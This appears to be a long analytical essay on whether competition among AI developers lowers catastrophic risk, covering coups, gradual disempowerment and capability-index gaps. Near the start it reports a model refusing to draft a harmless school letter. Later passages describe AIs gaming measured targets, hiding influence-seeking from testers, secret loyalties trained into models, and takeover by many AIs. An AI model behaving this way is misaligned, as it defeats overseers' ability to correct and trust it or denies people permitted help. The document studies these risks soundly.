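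A refusal can also be a flaw. Zuckerberg mentions a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school, on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Under a monopoly, the writer would have no other model to try. With competitors, the writer can turn to another model, and so can a security engineer whose harmless request looks like hacking. But a real hacker can do the same, so having several suppliers weakens every refusal, including the ones that most people want.

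Konwinski also writes that "safety is error correction", and argues that medicine and aviation became safe because capable people could openly challenge one another and find mistakes. Similarly, according to the Foresight-linked post, a single organisation usually spends less on testing than a whole industry does, which makes its tests easier for a deceptive AI to fool. Naam would like developers to use each other's AIs "to check each other's AIs", which assumes that one AI can reliably catch another misbehaving.

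This argument supports openness more than it supports competition. Rival companies have commercial reasons to hide the details that outsiders would need to find their mistakes. Konwinski recognizes this and does not regard a few closed laboratories as a truly competitive market. He says that the universities that produced many of the ideas behind modern AI can hardly get access to the most advanced systems, and that the best researchers can reach the frontier only by joining a company. He proposes a research commons with public and charitable money, a large supply of computing power and the best available models. He admits that its budget would still not match those of the biggest private laboratories.

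### Nobody owns the only one

The strongest reason for wanting several developers is political. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize or keep power in a country has needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to shoot, officials have to issue orders, and somebody has to keep the power stations running. In August 1991 the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

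*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check. If machines can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group no longer needs the consent of the people who used to do it. The report describes three ways this could happen, and competition obstructs some much more than others.

In one scenario, a few people have exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at things like weapons design, military strategy and hacking. For example, executives whose company's research AI has begun to improve quickly could keep copies without safeguards for their own use and run a million of them. They would then have something like a large intelligence service, with no employees who might resign, leak or refuse orders. They could use it to plan the seizure of a government, find the weak points in its military computers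 and design weapons it could not counter.

A rival model of similar strength makes nearly every stage of such a plot harder. The government can buy an AI about as good as the plotters' and have it search the same military computers for the same weak points. A new weapon is less likely to come as a surprise if another laboratory could have designed it. Journalists, courts and opposition parties can also have capable AI that the plotters cannot switch off. To regain exclusive access, the plotters would have to corrupt or disable every company near the frontier, which would require more accomplices and create more chances for somebody to reveal the plot.

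Competing models make the world safer only if people outside the leading laboratory can use models close to the best one. A laboratory whose products match its competitors' can still have much stronger models that it has not released. Meta calls it the "most dangerous scenario" when leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share their capabilities with several independent parties so that no small group has sole access to them. Competition produces some of this sharing without anyone planning it, because companies earn revenue by releasing good models.

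Another route is a secret loyalty, where someone inside a developer trains a model to behave normally until it has a chance to serve one particular person. The model may pass this loyalty on to its successors, since it helps to build them. An army that buys all its AI from that developer could then turn against its own government within hours. If the army takes advantage of competition and buys from three companies, it still has most of its systems when one company's models are compromised, and it can use one company's models to examine another's.

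The last route is the open one, in which a head of state commissions AI systems that obey the head of state personally. Competition may do harm here, because only one company has to accept. If each of five companies has an 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is only 33 percent. The three researchers propose a common rule that AI working for the state must follow the law and must not assist a coup. A single developer could in principle adopt that rule as easily as five could, but if it broke the rule, there would be no other developer to turn to.

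In 2015, Alexander doubted that private domination was a serious danger. He wrote that governments notice when somebody becomes a quarter as powerful as they are, and that they break up companies that grow too strong. A company would need a fast takeoff to overpower a state before the state could react, and he expected that nobody would control the AI in a fast takeoff anyway. This is a fair reply to stories about a firm conquering a country from outside, but a much weaker reply to *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which the person seizing power may already command the army and needs an obedient AI, not one that becomes superhuman in a month.

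In a short essay on "singleton" and "plural" futures, Naam argues that those who want a single AI carry the burden of proof. The fear of a runaway system, he writes, comes mostly from thought experiments, while the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history. That history shows what dictators do, but not that AI will create one, because nobody has yet used AI to take over a state. The coup scenarios depend on future capabilities just as the runaway scenarios do. Still, Naam's fear needs fewer new assumptions, since most countries have had would-be autocrats and AI would only have to make them less dependent on other people.

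Meta goes further than Naam and claims that there is "no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence". People want incompatible things, so a single system would have to put some people's values above others', however well its makers had trained it. But Meta concedes in the same statement that the balance might not hold. An AI improving its own efficiency could in theory get a hundred times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. A laboratory with 2 percent of the world's computing power would then have the equivalent of 200 percent, against 98 percent for everyone else. Zuckerberg's simplest answer is that several laboratories might reach this stage together, and he adds that the large majority of computing power should serve people's own goals. He is describing a balance that somebody has to build and maintain, and he does not claim that competition has already removed the danger.

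### Five companies, ten minds

Kokotajlo thinks power would be almost as concentrated with a handful of AI companies as with one. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in September 2025, he pictured one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. Copies of a model have the same values, so "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything, from what robot armies do to what people read on their phones. If researchers learned to set those values precisely, a few chief executives would choose them, which he also finds terrifying.

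He can imagine progress spread across millions of small chip clusters with different owners, but he doesn't expect it without international coordination, because huge training runs and data centres have such large advantages.

The strength of his objection depends on whether an AI's conduct comes mainly from its training or from its user. Two opposing lawyers may have gone to the same law school and still fight hard for their clients. If AIs are like that, ten models can serve billions of people with conflicting aims. Meta has this in mind when it defines alignment as sharing a person's goals and not the company's. If the values from training prevail whenever something important is at stake, the million copies are a single faction. The same model may do both, following its user on almost everything and its maker on the few questions that would matter in a crisis.

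Supporters of open-weight models also reply that anyone with suitable hardware can retrain such a model, so its developer no longer controls its values. Naam sees open weights as a layer of protection on top of competition between closed laboratories. In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed a letter supporting open weights. Alexander discusses the letter in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* and thinks open weights could decide whether people enter the age of AGI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

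He also acknowledges that open weights give people limited power. In 2015 he had assumed that AI would consist of clever algorithms, so that anyone who obtained them could run a frontier laboratory. It turned out to need enormous amounts of computing power. People who download a model today can use it but cannot develop it much further, and he reckons that the best open model trails the closed frontier by about six months. This makes open release less dangerous than he once feared, but also a weaker answer to Kokotajlo, because a few companies still decide what the next frontier models will be like, even if millions of people have copies of older ones.

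Kokotajlo's own remedy would allow a few dominant AIs, provided that everyone could vote on the values developers give them and had guaranteed rights and a share of the profits. A constitution similarly spreads power without creating more governments. His remedy would need institutions that do not exist and a reliable method of putting the chosen values into an AI, so it is no closer to being achieved than Meta's balance. But it does mean that having many developers is one of several ways to disperse power.

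### Calm for a different reason

Some people doubt the runaway scenario regardless of how many developers there are. The best known are the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI's benefits and risks come mostly from its deployment, which is slow wherever mistakes could have serious consequences. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because each improvement had to be tested cautiously on real roads before work on the next could begin.

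They are also doubtful about automated AI research. They cite a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers. They expect AI's role in AI research to keep growing gradually, as it has for years, with no single moment when self-improvement begins.

Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the twenty years spent on self-driving cars reflect how much data present AIs need, which could change. The group also expects gradual growth, but it notes that "exponential and even superexponential graphs" are gradual too. It argues that the most reckless adopters will set the pace of deployment, not the most careful hospital.

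Caution and regulation slow AI down in medicine and on the roads, but much less inside an AI laboratory, where the staff adopt each new model at once and a failed experiment kills nobody. A runaway would begin in such a laboratory, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that self-improvement might "perhaps" bring unbounded speedups in methods. A Fortune (2015) columnist expressed a simpler version of their confidence three days after OpenAI's launch was announced, writing that history shows humans harnessing technology and not the other way round.

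If these sceptics are right, a monopolist could not produce a runaway system either, and competition deserves no credit for preventing one. Naam shares much of their doubt. He thinks recursive self-improvement is unlikely to lead to runaway superintelligence, and he compares AI to the printing press and the mobile phone rather than to nuclear weapons. His confidence therefore rests on two separate claims, that one AI probably can't run away and that several owners are safer than one. Evidence of a fast takeoff would weaken the first claim, but it would weaken the second only if the takeoff left one developer without close rivals or left nobody in control of the AIs.

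That helps to explain why Naam would reconsider plural AI if he believed that a single model could threaten extinction by itself. He asks for "extremely strong evidence (not just hypotheticals)" in his essay on singleton and plural futures. This standard is workable for hacking, since the damage would mount in public and governments could respond. It is harder to apply to a takeover. Alexander, though content to wait and see about open weights, argues that a superintelligence planning to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready, so the first unmistakable sign might come too late. Naam's opponents would have to convince him with weaker evidence, such as models that deceive their testers or escape from their test environments, and he would have to decide how many of those incidents amount to more than a hypothetical.

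## The case that danger does not need a single winner

Many AI models together might threaten extinction even if no single model could. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the danger as nearly all humans permanently losing power, whether to one AI system or to many. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which are at our mercy even though humans compete constantly and no single human or institution rules the world. If he is right, the third step in the argument from competition fails, because a single runaway model is only one form of the main danger.

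Carlsmith, who wrote the report at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, considers AIs that make plans, understand how they could gain power over people, and outdo the best humans at something that confers power, such as research or persuasion. He thinks humans would be in a tenuous position if nearly all the most capable AIs of this kind sought power in ways nobody intended and also drove most scientific and economic growth. Neither condition requires one system to be ahead. Four companies could sell equally good AIs that had all developed the same tendency to seek power because their training was similar. Those AIs might compete for customers and never ally against people, yet between them take over the running of factories, banks and laboratories.

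Carlsmith separates several things that people tend to lump together as "takeoff". Progress can be fast, break with past trends, leave one actor far ahead, come from AI-driven feedback, or come from one system that improves itself. He thinks these can make an important difference, but that serious risks can arise without any of them. Close competition is mainly evidence that no actor is far ahead. In April 2021 he put the chance of this kind of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, a figure he described as highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent.

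He also calls the comparison with other species suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled their fate. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people decide how to train AIs and where to use them. The comparison therefore shows that rivals can jointly disempower a third party, but it doesn't explain how people would become that third party. Other writers have proposed several quite different ways this could happen.

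### Wages fall to the price of a copy

Bostrom gave a chapter of *Superintelligence* to worlds in which no single agent takes over. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a summary for an online reading group, he assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, that there is little regulation, and that property rights are secure. If an accountant charges $40 an hour and an AI does equally good work for $2 worth of chips and electricity, few clients will pay the accountant much more than $2. The accountant can retrain, but the same thing happens if AI can also do the next job. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of capital, which includes the AIs, and people who own nothing depend on charity or redistribution.

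Bostrom uses the horse as a precedent. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful, until cars and tractors replaced them. In a passage that the blog Afflictor quotes, he writes that the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s.

In remarks quoted in the reading-group summary, Cowen, the economist who endorsed Sacks's post, had earlier said that smart machines would always complement human workers rather than simply replace them. He had been listening to a doctor whose job sounded to him more like that of a friend, persuader and motivational coach, and he expected wealthy people to keep paying for such services. Others appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In the LessWrong discussion *what about the horses*, a commenter answers that a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes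 to start up, so wherever an AI is even slightly better than a person, its owner can make more copies of it. A participant in *agi will not make labor worthless* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task but does not guarantee that the pay will buy enough food.

Economic theory alone doesn't settle whether wages would fall. The average wage is output per worker multiplied by workers' share of output, and full automation would probably raise output per worker but lower that share. To use invented numbers, if output per worker rises twentyfold while workers' share drops from 60 percent to 2 percent, the average wage falls by a third. If output per worker rises fiftyfold with the same drop in share, the average wage rises by two thirds. In both cases workers' earnings are only 2 percent of the economy, so businesses have much less reason to make what workers want.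 Even if Cowen is right about pay, people could still lose most of their economic influence unless they owned a good part of the capital.

Digital workers can also multiply. Bostrom argues that if every new AI receives resources from a common pool, the AIs that copy themselves most will become the majority, and their numbers will grow until the pool runs short. Requiring whoever makes a copy to pay for it would avoid this. A commenter on the summary adds a political problem. Most people believe that everyone should have a vote, that nearly everyone may reproduce, and that nobody may buy an election. If AIs counted as persons, anyone with enough money could buy an election by creating voters, so a country could hardly keep all three principles.

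Having several AI companies does nothing to stop the fall in wages and may speed it up, because the low prices that benefit AI's customers also make it harder for human workers to compete.

### Targets that come apart from what people want

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the safety researcher Paul Christiano worries about the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A machine can learn to reduce reported crime by trying things and counting the reports, but it can't learn to prevent crime this way, because nobody has a count of the crimes that go unreported. Christiano rejects the usual image of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise.

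Suppose a city lets an AI run its police force and rewards it when complaints fall and residents say they feel safe. At first the AI sends patrols to the right streets, and crime falls. Later, the easiest ways left to raise its scores are to make the complaint form so difficult that few people finish it and to put out a stream of reassuring news. Residents notice, so the city adds an independent survey, and the AI learns to do well on that too. After many such repairs, the officials no longer understand the system. They buy a second AI to audit it, but they can judge the auditor only by another measurement. Christiano expects people to eventually lose the ability to correct such systems, perhaps without any moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

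He expects something similar to happen to shareholders, which matters if many owners are supposed to keep many AIs in check. An investor whose wealth keeps growing on paper might try to spend some of it on schools. If the investor's AI advisers earn their fees by pleasing clients, sending favorable reports about the schools may be easier than improving them. Competition between advisers won't help if clients choose the one with the most favorable reports.

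The second half of Christiano's account is about AIs that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and scoring well helps an AI gain influence, so such an AI may pass the same tests as one that simply does its job. He expects these systems to behave for as long as people could recover from their misbehaviour. In his scenario, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack then strains many automated systems at once, some of them stop cooperating, and each failure sets off others. In a quieter version, generals give an order and discover that their automated army ignores it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people who had handed their work to 100 billion AI employees could not simply reverse course, because they would have no alternative and the AIs could stop them.

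All of this assumes that researchers fail to build AIs that try to do what their users intend. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, argued in July 2026 in Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that when today's models go wrong, the failure is still related to the task. He says a model may satisfy the letter of an instruction, or break a common-sense rule to finish the task, but it does not usually pretend to work while secretly pursuing a separate aim. That is evidence against hidden influence-seekers, at least for now, but it does not reduce the concern about the police force, where the danger is an AI that satisfies the letter of its instructions but not their intent.

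### Competition that nobody chose

Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a scenario in which several technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that use it make decisions faster, and firms that don't fall behind, so nearly everyone adopts it. The most automated companies in mining, construction, power and manufacturing start to trade mainly with one another, forming a network that Critch calls the "production web". Before long, these companies can run without supplies from anyone else. They replace their remaining staff and give them generous retirement packages.

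For a while everybody gets richer. The web sells goods so cheaply that a court cannot find a harmed consumer, and American competition law is mostly about harm to consumers. Countries that strictly regulate the web fall behind countries that don't, and then relax their rules. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and would have to fight something like a civil war to shut them down. The factories keep using up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

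Critch retells the story with different details, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers or banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed, and it ends the same way each time. He calls the process "agent-agnostic" because it does not depend on who carries out each step. He compares it to friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others walk on and the straggler catches up, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person. Similarly, repairing or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough, because a competitor would take over its role, so Critch would also want to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

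Readers of the essay asked why a firm whose AI served its shareholders would let those shareholders suffocate. Critch replied that the AI chief executive might begin by consulting the board regularly. In his scenario, the board finds that these meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to decide more by itself. Every board wishes the others would stop handing over decisions, but the first to stop would put its own company at a disadvantage.

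How far this goes depends on how much keeping people involved slows a firm's growth. In an invented example, one firm reinvests everything and doubles in size every year, while a rival that starts at the same size spends a little on its owners' welfare and grows by 95 percent. After ten years the rival still has about 44 percent of their combined size. But if it also waits for human approval, and this cuts its growth to 50 percent a year, it ends up with about 5 percent. Even in fierce competition, then, a firm may be able to keep spending on human needs, but it may fall far behind if it waits for human decisions. Critch's scenario is much more plausible if waiting slows growth a lot, and nobody knows how much it will do so when AIs can do most of a manager's work.

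### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry from firms to the economy, culture and the state. People influence these institutions openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because the institutions cannot run without them. A government that wants tax revenue and a capable army has reason to educate its citizens and keep them reasonably content. The researchers think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

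Their nearest historical example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Such a state needs less from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If it also had automated police, it would not have to worry about officers refusing orders. Davidson and his co-authors fear that a coup plotter might remove that check on purpose, but here it would disappear because each ministry buys whatever works best.

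The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would make people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Culture may not provide much of a check either. Movements that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them, but AIs could keep spreading a harmful ideology even if few people were left to believe it. The researchers distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but have little say, from one in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Either could happen without any AI seeking power, and each AI may be doing what its user asked.

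The oil comparison has limits. Norway discovered a large oil field in 1969 and is still a democracy, with strong courts and high taxes on ordinary incomes. It had established those institutions before the oil money came. A country that secures its citizens' rights and incomes while it still needs their labour may likewise preserve those protections afterwards. But Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army, so it is weak evidence about a state that needs hardly anyone.

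### More people with dangerous tools

People can misuse AI even if the economy stays the same and the AI obeys them. Attackers can switch models as easily as other customers, so a careful company's safeguards protect the public only if no comparable model is easier to misuse. The level of protection depends on the most capable model with weak safeguards. Each new developer near the frontier could be careless, and users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

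The number of people with access matters too. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would try to start a pandemic if an AI could guide them through it. The expected number of such people is 0.01 if a laboratory limits access to 10,000 biologists, and 100 if 100 million people can use the model. The true share of willing attackers may be far smaller. Most of them would fail, since biological weapons also require materials, equipment and practical skill, but one success would be enough to start a pandemic. A monopolist that released its model's weights would expose the public in the same way, so this is a stronger objection to wide release than to competition itself.

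Like Naam, Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, but he is less sure about biology. Because open models keep improving, he thinks developers will not always be able to block access to dangerous information, and that refusals are a way to "buy time". If open models trail the frontier by about six months, as Alexander estimates, one closed laboratory acting alone can delay access by roughly that long. That time would have to be used for measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting new viruses early and producing vaccines quickly, some of which would take years to build.

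Barak also worries about concentrated power, and he does not conclude that only a few people should have powerful AI. He wants restrictions to be narrow and aimed at measurable risks. He thinks that if intelligence depends on computing power, and well-meaning people control most of the computing power, they can often outmatch attackers even when everyone has access to some AI. This is Altman's old hope that many good AIs would contain a few bad ones, with the added condition that the good ones have more computing power and use it wisely.

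### Votes, laws and time to respond

Critch and Kulveit's group describe what happens if people keep following their immediate incentives, and people may decide not to. Barak thinks a permanent underclass is "not tenable" in a country that remains democratic. He observes that neither major party in the United States has many members who believe in a completely free market on principle, and that dislike of AI is one of the few things that unite voters on both sides. He expects the government would have to respond if AI made most voters poorer. He would also give legislatures, courts and the press strong AIs to watch the executive, since an AI monitor can read far more documents than any human watchdog could.

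Barak's reply is a good answer to Bostrom's account of wages, because majorities have often taxed the rich and could do so again. It is a weaker answer to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that the vote might lose its force once the state no longer needed voters for anything else. Barak himself fears that AI could help turn a democracy into a dictatorship. His reply therefore works best if voters act early.

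Slow change should give people time to act. Carlsmith expects that weaker AIs will misbehave in ways people can catch and correct, and that a frightening incident could lead to recalls, new laws or even international bans. Nuclear accidents contributed to a sharp reduction in nuclear power in countries like the United States, and countries have mostly avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. But time helps only if somebody is willing to act and accept the sacrifices it requires, and Carlsmith cites climate change as a counterexample. The greenhouse effect was first calculated in 1896, governments began to pay attention at the highest level in the late 1960s, and scientists reached a consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions are still a problem.

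Warnings may also become rarer without AIs becoming safer. If developers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. A more capable AI can better predict which misbehaviour people will notice, so a fall in incidents could mean that AIs are safer or that they are better at avoiding detection. Gradual progress gives investigators more chances to find out which explanation is right.

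### What would count as evidence

Some of these accounts are hard to test because growing prosperity is consistent with them. Christiano expects people to get richer for a while, and Kulveit and colleagues think economic growth could hide people's loss of influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies risks by their causes, describes gradual loss of control as unintended, caused by many agents, and not defined by any single event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they combine a slow loss of human power with uninterrupted technical progress. If AI stopped improving while it still needed human partners, most of these scenarios would stop at the first step, although people could still misuse existing models.

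The forecasts differ widely, partly because there is little evidence to base them on. In a 2024 passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gave a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI after AGI and die out as a result. Carlsmith's estimate covers a somewhat different danger, but the two estimates are too far apart for that difference to explain the whole gap. Still, each route implies some predictions that observers could check.

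| Route | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap digital workers | Labour's share of income falls for years in many countries, and displaced workers find no comparable jobs | The share stays steady although AI can do most office work |
| Measurable targets | Official scores improve while independent checks get worse, and operators cannot repair the system | Auditors keep finding and fixing such gaps, even in AIs more capable than themselves |
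| Automated firms | Boards give up human approval because their rivals have done so | Firms that keep human approval hold their market share, or rivals agree on limits and observe them |
| Institutions without people | Governments that live on AI revenue start to ignore elections or cut back rights | Voters in highly automated countries still remove governments and win a share of the income |
| Misuse | Unskilled people carry out serious attacks with help from widely available models | Capable open models circulate for years and serious attacks do not increase |

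For most of these routes, Kulveit's group suggests measures that somebody could collect now. They include AI's share of economic output, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs make, and the amount of money AIs spend without supervision. The group would also track the complexity of legislation, since citizens can hardly influence laws they cannot understand. By the figures it cites, labour's share of US output has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. That is a useful baseline, but it comes from an economy that could not run without human workers.

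Harm could also come by several routes at once. Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of many smaller failures rather than a single event. In the same few years, a country might lose tax revenue from wages, suffer a cyberattack and let an automated agency hide its mistakes. Each problem might look only moderate on its own, so a government that waited for one of them to reach an alarming level could act too late.

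## How close the leading developers are

The argument from competition depends first on the leading models being close to one another in ability. Checking this requires a common scale, because no single test stays useful for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and the test can no longer separate them.

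Epoch's solution is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. The method, item response theory, was developed for examinations, where pupils who sat different papers need comparable marks. It estimates an ability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a* for each benchmark, so that

*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))*

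Epoch AI fits one of these S-shaped curves to each benchmark. It can then compare two models tested on different sets of benchmarks, as long as enough other models were tested on both sets.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.3. A model with an ability of 150 gets half the questions right, and one at 152 gets about 65 percent. A model at 165 gets 98.9 percent, and one at 167 gets 99.4. Both pairs are two points apart in ability, but their scores differ by about 15 percentage points in the first pair and only 0.5 in the second. Old tests therefore make strong models look closer than they are, and the index can measure the distance between them only if Epoch keeps adding harder tests.

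The units are arbitrary, since Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. To interpret them, we need to know how fast the record rises. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The record for models without such reasoning rose by 6 points a year.

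### Seventeen changes at the top

GPT-4 held first place on the index for about a year. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by the summer of 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest stay after GPT-4, at just over three months.

The lead has changed hands less often than the number of record-setting models suggests. Epoch's data from 1 September 2026 contain 17 such models, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Eight of them were OpenAI models that beat OpenAI's own record. The other nine moved first place from one company to another, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI held first place for about 73 percent of those two and a half years, Anthropic for about 23 percent, and Google for 39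 days over two periods. OpenAI's longest unbroken lead lasted seven months.

Sacks was therefore right to say in August 2025 that companies overtake one another. The index does not support the stronger claim that five companies take turns in the lead, because neither Meta nor xAI has set a record on it.

### From points to weeks

In September 2026, OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on Epoch's index, and Anthropic's best model scored 165. At 14 points a year, that gap is about seven weeks of progress, which is also the median time at the top of the index.

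Seven weeks is too small a gap to measure reliably with Epoch's scores. The 90 percent interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which corresponds to more than five months of progress, so the safest reading is that the two companies were roughly level. Converting points to weeks also assumes that the current pace continues. At the older pace of 6 points a year, the same two points would be a lead of four months.

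The gaps to the other developers are larger. The figures below, from Epoch's September data, compare each developer's best model with the best model from any developer on the day of Sacks's "Goldilocks" post and on 1 September 2026, before the index included Astra.

| Developer | Points behind, 9 August 2025 | Best model, 1 September 2026 | Points behind | Months behind at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
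| Anthropic | 5.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | 9.4 | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google | 4.2 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | 5.2 | Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| xAI | 3.1 | Grok 4.6 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 8.0 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Meta | 17.0 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

If Meta was one of the five companies that Sacks placed at the frontier, he overstated its position, because its best model was then 17 points, or more than a year, behind the leader. On these figures, the field had tightened by September 2026. Meta had made up most of that gap, and all eight developers were within about six months of the leader.

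Astra's score of 167 widened the gaps within days, though the other developers' models had not become any worse. Google's best model was now about 10 points behind, and the best models from xAI and Meta were 11 to 12 points behind, or eight to ten months. A follower's gap depends heavily on whether the leader or the follower released a model last, so a single measurement is weak evidence of how close the developers are.

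A fairer comparison uses two moments when OpenAI had just set a record. Right after GPT-5, Google was 4 points behind, xAI 3 and Anthropic 6. Right after Astra, Google was 10 points behind, xAI 11 and Anthropic 2. This supports the view that the field split during the year into two leaders and a group of followers, although one large release could undo the split.

### China and the open models

Every record-setting model since 2023 has been American. Using data to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind Fable 5, near the short end of that range. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed K3's score on 5 March 2026, also a little over four months before Moonshot released K3 on 16 July.

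In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), David Sacks noted that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to take the top place on the Frontend Code Arena, an evaluation platform. He warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race and argued for light regulation. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also produced a report on Chinese models. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI companies, did not doubt the report. He agreed that China was closing the gap and denied only that American regulation was the reason.

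Others think that benchmarks understate how far behind the Chinese models are. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an industry review written that spring, put the real lag at about eight months. It argued that Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in everyday use, and that their developers draw on American models, either by training on their output or by concentrating on what has already worked in the United States. If so, Chinese developers are close partly because of American work. If the American leaders slowed down, Chinese progress might slow too, and the gap might not close.

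The gap between DeepSeek and the leading model has changed considerably within a few months. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #166*, called it an impressive piece of engineering but not a frontier model. He thought a shortage of computing power had forced the company to focus on efficiency, and that publishing its methods let rivals copy them. The Pro version was then about 12 points behind OpenAI's best model. By 13 August, an updated version had gained six points, while the highest score by any model had risen by less than one. Astra then widened the gap to nearly its original size.

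Many of the Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, which is shorter than Alexander's estimate of six. But Epoch also gives the average gap as 8 points, which at 14 points a year would be nearly seven months.

The two figures can differ because the record rises in jumps. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, raising the record from about 150 to 153 in one step. But when K2.6 was released, the leader was 7.5 points ahead, which is more than six months of progress at the average pace. Comparing dates shows how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The gap in points is at least as good a guide to how long the follower still needs to catch up, and here it gives a longer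 estimate.

Developers can catch up using far fewer resources than the leaders did. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and scored within two points of it less than six months later. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but Second Thoughts also reports that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls tenfold each year, so a follower aiming at last year's level can spend much less. However, each new frontier model has tended to cost more than the one before, which limits how many companies can go from following to leading.

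### A duopoly, and then a third company

On 13 September 2026 Sacks addressed the heads of the two leading companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Amodei had written that developers should "pace the frontier", and Altman had agreed. Sacks told them to go ahead without waiting for anyone's permission, because "the two of you have a duopoly on frontier intelligence" by market share, revenue growth and model capability. He also referred to competitors "who aren't even at the frontier", in the text that Townhall reproduced.

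Sacks added that the two companies had "claimed the lead is widening because of recursive self-improvement". He did not quote either company saying this, and he admitted that he could not see what they saw in their laboratories. The post is therefore good evidence that he had changed his mind about the number of leaders, but not that the lead was widening.

His wording also suited his purpose, because if two companies set the pace, they can slow down on their own, without an exemption from competition law or a regulator to restrain everyone else. In July, when he was arguing that regulation would cost America its lead, it had suited him better to describe the Chinese competition as close. Each description fits some of the figures. On 1 September, OpenAI and Anthropic had made the eight highest-scoring models on Epoch's index, and the ninth was Kimi K3.

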